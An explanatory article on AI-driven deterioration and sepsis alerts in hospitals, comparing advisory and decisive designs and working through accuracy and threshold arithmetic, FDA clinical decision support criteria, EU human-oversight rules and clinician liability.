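# Advisory and decisive AI alerts in hospitals: clinician judgement, alert fatigue and false reassurance

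## How a hospital alert works and what makes it advisory or decisive

A hospital alert is a message that software sends to clinical staff when the data in a patient's electronic record suggest a problem. Alerts are one form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Some alerts concern a drug dose or a redundant blood test, while others concern the patient's condition. For alerts about a patient's condition, the software uses vital signs and other data to compute an early warning score, which estimates the risk of deterioration, and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. These alerts usually target sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and sudden deterioration from any cause.

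*Developing useful early warning and prognostic scores for COVID-19* (Coughlan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) dates the first early warning scores to the late 1990s. The main purpose of these scores was to prevent cardiac arrests on ordinary wards by getting sick patients into intensive care sooner. Many hospitals pair such scores with a rapid response team, which comes to assess a patient who may be deteriorating.

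An advisory alert gives a clinician something to consider and leaves the decision and the action to them, while a decisive alert triggers, blocks or in practice dictates an action. Most hospitals present AI alerts as advisory. A hospital that chooses advisory alerts relies on its clinicians to catch the software's errors without missing its correct warnings. There is now a good deal of research on whether they manage this.

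### One alert from start to finish

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes an advisory alert that Stanford Hospital in California ran on four general medical units from 2021. Every 15 minutes, a model called the Epic Deterioration Index takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record, which holds vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes, and returns a score between 0 and 100. When the score reaches 65, the system sends the patient's nurse and physician an automated message with instructions to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist of possible reasons for a decline. The team should then consider preventive steps, but the protocol doesn't require any particular one. The hospital had first tested the model on 6,232 of its own patients, looking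 for warnings that came 6 to 18 hours ahead, early enough for staff to act.

Each step in this sequence can fail, beginning with the data. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where nurses usually measured vital signs at least four times a day and the software recalculated its score whenever a nurse entered a new set. Even a model that runs every 15 minutes will reuse an early-morning blood pressure reading if nobody has taken another since. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) says more generally that data often reach the record late or in inconsistent form, and that clinicians often notice subtle signs first.

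Hospitals can also run a model silently, so that it computes and stores scores without showing them to clinicians or sending an alert. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model this way in 2024 across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, to measure its accuracy before the hospitals considered using it.

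The sequence ends with a person, who may or may not respond. For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) spent 55 hours observing 12 wards at two British hospitals. Nurses there weighed the score against information it does not include. On one ward, the two sickest patients had bleeding in the oesophagus, but neither had a score high enough to trigger a response because both were stable at the time. Elsewhere, one nurse did not know that her patient had a high score, and others explained that abnormal readings were usual for a particular patient. The study covers a single hospital trust and does not count how often any of this happened, but it shows staff using discretion even where a written protocol specifies what to do.

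### What the scores take in and put out

NEWS2, the second version of the UK's National Early Warning Score, is simple enough to work out by hand. The Royal College of Physicians launched the original in 2012 and the revision in 2017. NEWS2 uses six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each adds 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 more.

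The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) assigns points to bands of readings for each vital sign. Suppose a patient is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air (1), a systolic pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1), and is fully alert (0). No single reading is extreme, but the total is 6, and the threshold for urgent review is 5.

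The response depends on the total score. At 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. A total of 5 or 6, or a score of 3 on any one measurement, calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor. When the total is 5 or 6, an acute-care nurse may also carry out the review. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should make an emergency assessment.

The simplicity of NEWS2 has drawbacks. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out that the score takes no account of age, frailty or laboratory results. Coughlan and colleagues add that a patient on oxygen gets 2 points however much they need, so someone who starts to need more can keep the same score.

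Machine-learned scores draw on more of the record, and an algorithm, rather than the developers, sets the weights by fitting them to past patients' data and outcomes. The best known in American hospitals come from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic records. Its Deterioration Index, the model in the Stanford alert, uses ordinal logistic regression, a method that combines weighted inputs to place patients on an ordered scale of severity. It estimates the risk that a patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die in hospital. Unlike NEWS, whose workings are public, the Deterioration Index is proprietary. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a study from the University of Michigan's hospitals, noted that the details of the index's structure and training were not public.

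The Epic Sepsis Model is narrower, predicting only sepsis, but it too returns a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, used a form of logistic regression. The second, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each is fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count for August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were on version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Version 2's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that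 it uses 66 features, drawn from 900 candidates.

The score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals, because they can retrain version 2 on their own patients and choose their own threshold. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at a threshold of 14 but not at 37.

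### Accuracy on a ward of 100 patients

Four measures describe how often an alert is right, and they are easy to mix up. In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 10 will deteriorate in the next day. The software flags 26 patients, including 8 of those 10.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alert | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

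Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (72 of 90, or 80%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (8 of 26, or 31%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it (72 of 74, or 97%).

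Sensitivity and specificity describe how an alert performs among patients who did or did not deteriorate, but nobody on the ward knows a patient's outcome when the alert fires. The nurse knows only the alert's result, and predictive values give the probability that the result is correct. Even with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, about seven in ten alerts will be for patients who were not going to deteriorate, if about one patient in ten deteriorates overall.

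The predictive values also depend on how common the condition is. If only 5 of the 100 patients were going to deteriorate, the same software would correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag 19. Its positive predictive value would drop to 17%, within the 13% to 26% range that Wong and colleagues measured for version 2 of the sepsis model. Negative predictive value, by contrast, looks good whenever the condition is rare. On the first ward, software that never sent an alert would have a negative predictive value of 90% but miss all ten patients who deteriorated.

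### From passive display to automatic order

Hospitals can attach very different consequences to the same score. The mildest is a passive display, which only makes the score visible to clinicians. In Seoul, ward staff see each patient's score as a colour in the patient list, from green for 0 to 2 up to red for 7 or more. They receive no message, so a busy nurse may not see the score.

An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they answer it. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* describes a prompt in an emergency department that fires when a patient's readings meet the criteria for severe sepsis. The responsible clinician has to confirm that infection is the cause, and the software opens a standard set of sepsis orders.

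A more demanding prompt requires the clinician to explain an override, which is a decision to dismiss the alert or not follow it. In intensive care, a clinician who orders a redundant test may see a prompt that allows the order with or without a written reason, according to *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*. The software at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx required less. It recommended a lactate test, a blood test used to gauge the severity of sepsis, and the record included a question about whether the clinician suspected infection. *Predictors of early progression to severe sepsis or shock* used the replies to select its patients. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, clinicians had to justify declining a referral, though that trial took place in outpatient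 clinics.

A hard stop blocks the order. After North Carolina passed a law limiting opioid prescriptions, one administrator interviewed for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* said the organisation had put alerts into its record system "so they cannot prescribe for more than that". But the same study defines a hard stop more broadly, as any prompt that requires a response before the prescriber can continue, and *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* allows for one that lifts after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. The narrower definition is more useful here, because an alert that a doctor can click through is still only a prompt.

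With an automatic call, the software summons staff directly. At a hospital in Seoul, when a patient's score reaches 7, the system texts the medical emergency team, the hospital's name for its rapid response team, and the text activates the team at any hour. Before August 2016, someone on the ward had to telephone. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes a graded scheme in Queensland, Australia, in which low scores lead to more frequent observations and the highest activate the emergency team at once. One system can therefore be advisory at one score and decisive at another. In *Predicting serious adverse events or a safety net*, Haegdorens (2023) objects to automated tools that send alerts without consulting the attending nurse. In Haegdorens's view, they only add to the workload, and the decision to call should stay with the people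 at the bedside, including the patient and family.

The last step is an automatic order. In 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018, the record system ordered a palliative care consultation by default for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024, *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*). Clinicians could cancel the order, but it is still decisive because it stood if they did nothing. A suggestion changes the patient's care only if someone acts on it. By the same test, the hard stop and the automatic call are decisive, since both take effect without anyone's agreement.

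The test works less well for alerts that are described as advisory. The Royal College of Physicians calls NEWS an aid to assessment and "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement". Yet under its own chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse immediately informs the medical team at a score of 5 or more. The software may only display the score, but if the ward treats the chart as binding, a score of 5 in practice requires the nurse to call.

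### What the output means and what it sets in motion

Whether an alert names a disease or gives only a risk does not determine how decisive it is, as the examples above show. The Seoul score names no disease, but it triggers a visit to the bedside by a team. The emergency-department rule has a definition of sepsis built into it, so its output is close to a diagnosis, yet it only prompts a clinician to confirm. The opioid limit blocks the prescription without any judgement about the patient's condition.

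It is a mistake to treat a risk flag as a diagnosis, whatever action the flag triggers. *Linezolid‐Associated Lactic Acidosis Triggering a Sepsis Alert*, a 2025 case report, describes a woman who was taking the antibiotic linezolid for a bone infection in her foot. Her blood lactate rose and the sepsis alert fired. She did have an infection, but the linezolid had caused the high lactate. Her doctors kept her on the drug for the remaining three days of the course, and her lactate was normal at follow-up. The alert had correctly identified a patient who met its criteria, but a clinician had to work out why she met them.

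The automatic call in Seoul brings a team to the patient, and that team decides on treatment. In more than a third of cases, it gave only advice. People often describe safe designs as having a clinician in the loop, meaning that a clinician reviews the software's output and can reject it before it affects care. At Stanford, clinicians had this control over everything that followed the message, but in Seoul they had it only over the treatment, not the call. The phrase therefore means little unless the reader knows which action it refers to.

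## The argument for suggestion-only alerts

Software that scores patients uses only the record, but bedside staff know things that are never recorded. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, or hear from a daughter that her father is not making sense today. Nurses on one British ward knew that their two sickest patients were bleeding, even though the patients' scores were low.

Leaving the decision with a clinician also gives the hospital a chance to catch the software's errors before they affect treatment. If an alert had automatically ordered fluids and new antibiotics, the woman on linezolid could have received treatment for the wrong problem.

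An advisory alert also leaves the same person responsible for the decision as before the software arrived. Doctors and nurses hold licences, owe their patients a duty of care, and can lose their licence or be sued if they fall short. None of this applies to software, so a hospital that lets an alert order treatment has to work out who is responsible for the order.

These are good reasons, but they support advisory alerts only if clinicians really do check what the software puts in front of them.

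### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises about how clinicians behave, and each can fail in its own way.

| Premise | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| The clinician notices the alert | Staff never open it, or close it without reading it |
| The clinician can judge it independently | Staff lack the time or information to form their own view, or their view shifts towards the software's output whether or not the output is right |
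| The clinician is free to disagree | Staff follow alerts they believe are wrong, because of a protocol, extra paperwork or fear of blame |
| The clinician disagrees more often when the alert is wrong than when it is right | Staff override correct alerts at least as often as wrong ones |
| The clinician cares for unflagged patients as carefully as if there were no system | Staff check unflagged patients less often, or react to their symptoms later, than they would without the software |

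A nurse's judgement can protect patients from a mistaken alert only if the nurse sees the alert and is free to disagree with it. Even then, clinicians may disagree with alerts that are correct.

In the hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 8 of the 26 alerts (31%) were correct. If staff override half the alerts regardless of which are correct, they act on 4 correct alerts and 9 wrong ones, so still only 31% are correct. They halve their work but dismiss the alerts for 4 patients whom the software had correctly identified. If they instead override 14 of the 18 wrong alerts and only 1 of the 8 correct ones, they act on 11 alerts, of which 7 (64%) are correct.

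In general, let *p* be the positive predictive value, *a* the share of correct alerts that clinicians follow, and *b* the share of wrong alerts that they follow. The share of followed alerts that are correct is then

*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

The share of followed alerts that are correct is higher than *p*, the share of all alerts that are correct, only if clinicians follow correct alerts at a higher rate (*a*) than wrong ones (*b*). If the two rates are equal, their review does not improve accuracy, even if it feels conscientious.

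An override rate on its own is therefore poor evidence about clinicians' judgement. In the better case above, staff overrode 15 of 26 alerts. The total would have been the same if they had dismissed all 8 correct alerts and 7 of the wrong ones. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to find out what happened to the patients.

Even a better-than-chance review is not always worth having. Staff in the better case avoided 14 unnecessary responses but dismissed one patient who went on to deteriorate. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on whether somebody would have noticed the patient anyway.

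The premise about unflagged patients is the easiest to overlook, because when it fails, there is no alert to count. The software on the same ward missed 2 of the 10 patients who deteriorated. Suppose nurses working without it would have spotted both in time. If they check on patients less often because no alert has appeared, and so miss one of the two, the system has harmed a patient it never flagged. Only a comparison with care given without the system could reveal this harm.

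### The four criteria in US law

Part of this argument is also in American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its requirements can include a review before a product goes on sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whose text govinfo, the US government's online publisher of laws, makes available. FDA divides it into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

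1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
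4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it uses. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on the exemption, classes a single blood glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs taken on separate occasions do not usually form a pattern by themselves. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives no cut-off, but in one of its examples, hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings count as a pattern.

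Criterion 3 closely resembles the distinction between advisory and decisive alerts. FDA interprets it as covering software that informs or influences a decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not meet the criterion.

Criterion 4 corresponds to the premise that clinicians can judge an alert independently, and FDA lists what they would need to do so. It recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the output should also show relevant information and flag anything missing or corrupted. FDA recommends providing this information even when a product is proprietary, as Epic's Deterioration Index is.

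Software can fail criterion 4 even when a decision is not urgent. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider them. FDA still counts the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the development and validation data, or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

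Under section 520(o)(3), Congress also lets the government end the exemption for a piece of decision support software if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider, among other factors, whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

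### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA's guidance is a non-binding interpretation of the statute. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3. Critics objected that the statute has no such condition, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. FDA still defended its position in January 2025, when it rejected a formal petition against the guidance, according to an article in the National Law Review.

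On 6 January 2026, FDA issued revised guidance that moved the discussion of urgency and automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4 but left a reference to time-critical decisions under criterion 3. Lawyers at Polsinelli pointed this out in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) and suggested that it might be an oversight. FDA removed the reference when it reissued the guidance on 29 January, describing the deletion as a minor correction to match the 6 January update.

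Law firms disagreed about what the move meant. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) said that by "walking back" urgency and automation bias, FDA had widened the ways clinicians could use software without it counting as a device. Covington concluded that FDA's overall approach to time-critical software "remains the same".

The text of the guidance supports Covington. FDA states that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. Since software must meet all four criteria, failing criterion 4 has the same result as failing criterion 3. Sheppard Mullin was right that the discussion had left criterion 3, but its summary did not mention that it had moved to criterion 4. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger, also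 lawyers, likewise found that the move changed nothing in practice, noting that FDA's examples still describe urgent software as failing criteria 3 and 4.

The FDA's reasoning starts with automation bias, the tendency to give software output more weight than the evidence warrants. The agency distinguishes commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. It says the bias is stronger in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

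FDA cites only one source for this, a 2004 conference paper on decision support in time-critical settings. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's briefing, criticises the agency for relying on an aerospace institute's publication from before smartphones were widespread, and adds that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The paper is weak evidence, and experiments with clinicians are better. But part of FDA's position does not depend on whether doctors are prone to over-reliance, because a doctor with only a few minutes cannot work through how a model weighed 66 features.

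FDA has never defined "time-critical", but its examples give some idea. It intends to oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant is not a priority. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it is unclear how FDA will treat software that predicts events between those timeframes. Most hospital alerts fall well outside that uncertain range because, like Stanford's, they warn of trouble only hours ahead.

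The January revision did loosen the rules for software that makes only one recommendation. In 2022, FDA expected a list of options. Now, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* stresses that FDA did not state that a single recommendation satisfies criterion 3, and that its enforcement policy may change. Cooley went further than FDA by concluding that such software can fall outside the definition of a device. An urgent sepsis alert cannot benefit from the change because it also fails criterion 4.

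### Why a sepsis alert is a device and a drug check may not be

FDA would regard sepsis-alert software as a device even if its message read only "Possible sepsis. Please consider assessing this patient." and the nurse could close it and do nothing. One example in FDA's guidance is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician.

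FDA explains that readers can assume an example meets any criterion it does not mention, and for the sepsis alert it mentions only criteria 3 and 4, so the data are not the problem. The alert fails criterion 3 because it points to a specific diagnosis, and the word "consider" does not change that. It fails criterion 4 because it supports a time-critical decision. A vendor could not fix either problem by softening the message.

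An alert can be a device even if it names no disease. In another of FDA's examples, software uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to spot deterioration, and FDA finds that it fails every criterion. Stanford's alert uses a wider range of data from the record, so the result under criteria 1 and 2 might differ, but its urgency alone would make it a device.

By comparison, a drug-interaction check looks for conflicts between a newly prescribed medicine and the patient's other medicines and allergies. It needs only a medication list and published information about drugs, not images or continuous signals, so it can meet criteria 1 and 2. The FDA lists such notifications among the functions that meet criterion 3.

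Whether the check meets criterion 4 depends on how the developer builds it. FDA advises linking each warning to a trusted, current source, such as the drug's official labelling. The prescriber can then review the basis of the warning independently by reading the source and deciding whether the conflict applies to this patient. The check would probably fail criterion 4 if it hid its source or if the developer intended it for use during a resuscitation. A check that blocked the prescription outright would be hard to reconcile with criterion 3 because it would direct the doctor's judgement, though FDA gives no example of such a check.

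Ordinary sepsis alerts and drug checks are both advisory, but only the sepsis alert is clearly a device. Device status depends on the data, the kind of output, the urgency and how easily a clinician can check the reasoning. It does not reliably show how much freedom a clinician has to disagree.

FDA's position on urgency is still awkward for hospitals. They defend advisory alerts on the ground that a clinician will check them, while FDA presumes that in an emergency the clinician won't have time. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because criterion 4 concerns the basis of the recommendation, and a nurse who knows nothing about the model can still examine the patient. That is a form of independent judgement, and for deterioration it may be the better one. But it works only if the nurse gets to the bedside and forms a view there that the alert has not already determined.

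### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output and stop the system.

AI-enabled medical devices are still subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules after the EU amended the Act in 2026, according to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The amendment postponed the rules for these devices by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current application date as 2 August 2028.

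In the US, software can fall outside device regulation partly because clinicians can review its output. But the EU requires regulated software to provide for human oversight, and the developer's other duties still apply.

### Who carries the responsibility

A less flattering explanation for advisory framing is that it mainly moves liability onto clinicians. DocNotes' blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) raises a related concern that sophisticated software can escape FDA oversight if its makers frame it as "support", avoid real-time urgency and explain it well enough, even though explanations vary in quality and automation bias is real.

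The ward of 100 patients illustrates the objection about liability. The model the vendor built and the threshold the hospital chose produced 18 false alarms and 8 correct warnings. If a nurse dismisses one of the 8, the record shows the warning, the time and the nurse's name. If the nurse acts on one of the 18 and the unnecessary treatment harms the patient, anyone can point out that the alert was only a suggestion. The nurse is exposed to liability either way, despite having had no say in how often the alert would be wrong.

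The wording of criterion 4 gives this some support. Congress tied the exemption to the developer's intent, and a developer can sincerely intend that nobody rely on its software even if busy staff routinely follow it. FDA suggests testing with users, but only "in some cases".

One reply is that clinicians were responsible for these decisions long before hospitals had alerts. Taking the decision away from the doctor would remove a check on the software without making the vendor any more careful. Even when the clinician is responsible, the vendor can still be at fault for an inaccurate model, and the hospital for a threshold that gives nurses too many false alarms. Section 520(o) defines which software is a device. It has no rule about who pays when a patient is harmed, which is for the courts to decide.

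The objection is also weaker, at least on regulation, for sepsis and deterioration alerts than for other software. These alerts support urgent decisions, so a vendor cannot exempt them from device law by calling them advice. The objection is stronger for slower decisions, where a well-documented recommendation can qualify for the exemption and the clinician may be the only person who checks it.

Still, the reply assumes that clinicians have real control. It is fair to hold a nurse responsible for ignoring a warning if the nurse had time to assess the patient and was free to decide either way, but much less fair if the nurse had 25 other alerts that day or the ward's protocol had already dictated the response. Both sides could accept that principle and still disagree about whether clinicians at a particular hospital can judge alerts for themselves and whether they can reject them without penalty.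 Studies of how fear of liability affects clinicians are directly relevant to the second question.

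## Thresholds and false alarms

The number of alerts a nurse has to check, and how many of them are wrong, depend on the model, how common the condition is, and the alert threshold. A hospital can do little about the first two in the short run, but it chooses the threshold. If it lowers the threshold, the software flags more of the patients who will become seriously ill and also more of those who won't. Raising it flags fewer of both. The model ranks patients in the same order either way, so changing the threshold can reduce missed cases only by adding false alarms, and vice versa.

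### Fewer alerts, more missed cases

Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 60,507 admissions to five hospitals of a North Carolina health system between June 2019 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 1,663 of those admissions. They report the model's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold from 5 to 10. Epic recommended a threshold from 5 to 8. Applying those rates to the study's admissions gives approximate counts for the five hospitals together.

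| Threshold | Patients flagged per day | Septic patients missed (of 1,663) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 83 | 5% |
| 6 | 41 | 133 | 6% |
| 8 | 30 | 249 | 8% |
| 10 | 22 | 366 | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 removes more than half of the alerts but more than quadruples the number of missed patients. Even at 10, about nine in ten alerts are false. The real daily counts would have been higher, because the study left out a third of all admissions, including transfers from other hospitals.

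The table also overstates how useful the alerts were, because it counts a septic patient as detected if the score reached the threshold at any point in the stay, even after doctors had started treatment.

### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

On the hypothetical ward, halving the number of patients who were going to deteriorate cut the positive predictive value from 31% to 17%. The general formula is

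positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The numerator is the share of all patients who get a correct alert. The denominator adds the share who get a false one. When prevalence is low, 1 − prevalence is close to 1, and even a small error rate among so many healthy patients produces more alerts than the few sick ones can.

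*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reported 1,114 sepsis cases in 331,061 visits to two children's emergency departments, or about one in 300 visits. At that rate, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 1.3%, with about 74 false alarms for each correct alert. With the same sensitivity, the alert would need a specificity of 99.7% for half of its alarms to be correct.

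High specificity can therefore be much less impressive than it sounds. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the first Epic model in Houston, where it flagged about 5% of patients and had a specificity of 95.3%. They also simulated an alert that fired at random, which had a specificity of 95.5%. Any alert that fires for one patient in twenty will not fire for about 95% of patients without sepsis, whatever triggers it.

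A better model helps, but less than its headline accuracy suggests. Researchers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on prevalence. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites for a model called Sepsis Watch. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.177 to 0.252.

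### The Michigan validation of 2021

The best-known count of false sepsis alarms is for the first version of Epic's model, which many organisations were still using in 2025, three years after the second came out. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, using a threshold of 6. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* notes that hundreds of US hospitals were using the model, although nobody had adequately evaluated it.

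Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The score reached the threshold in 6,971, but 1,709 of the septic patients never set off an alert. The rest follows by arithmetic:

- Correct alerts: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843.
- Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12%.
- False alerts: 6,971 − 843 = 6,128, or about seven for each correct one.

There were 14 patients without sepsis for each patient with it. The model flagged 33% of the septic patients and 17% of the others, so an alert was only about twice as likely for a patient who had sepsis. This halved the ratio of patients without sepsis to patients with it, from 14 to one overall to about seven to one among those flagged.

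Doctors also didn't need many of the correct alerts. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore produced 6,971 alerts in total, or about 38 for each patient whom clinicians had not already treated in time. This measure is harsher than positive predictive value but arguably fairer for an advisory alert, which is meant to change what a clinician does. It may be slightly too harsh, because an alert can be useful in ways other than prompting antibiotics, but it may also be too lenient in assuming that all 183 alerts could have led to earlier treatment.

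These figures count each hospitalisation once, however many times the score crossed the threshold. They average about 22 newly flagged patients a day.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, and that a higher one would be better for attending physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold to 7 or 8 would have reduced the false alarms, but the model had already missed 67% of septic patients at 6 and would have missed more.

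Two years later, Epic made the opposite point about the North Carolina study, which had used 8 as its main threshold and found that alerts came late. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, a spokesperson said that 8 was several points higher than most customers used and that a lower threshold would give more timely alerts. Epic was right both times about the error in question, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms and a lower one gives earlier alerts. But 6 and 8 were both within Epic's recommended range, and neither could have avoided both problems.

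The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. When Epic developed the model, it defined sepsis by the diagnosis codes that hospitals record for billing. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, one of the Michigan investigators accepted that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

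### What the 2026 studies found

The second version of the model does better. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four American health systems, using scores the software computed during care between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The study covered 227,091 emergency visits or hospital stays, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

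| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 3 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 3 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 4 |

The researchers ran the first version on the same patients, and at the same sensitivity its positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. The newer model performed better at every site and threshold. At Michigan, it caught 60% of septic patients with a positive predictive value of 13%, while the older model in the 2021 study caught a third with a value of 12%. This second comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

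MetroHealth had the most accurate of the four models, but a larger share of alerts were false there than in Oregon. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, which outweighed the difference in specificity.

Dutta and colleagues tested a version trained on about 250,000 earlier encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. In 198,494 new encounters, 5,832 of them with sepsis, its AUROC was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of septic patients with a positive predictive value of 11%, or about eight false alerts for each correct one. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20%, in the middle of the range that Wong and colleagues found.

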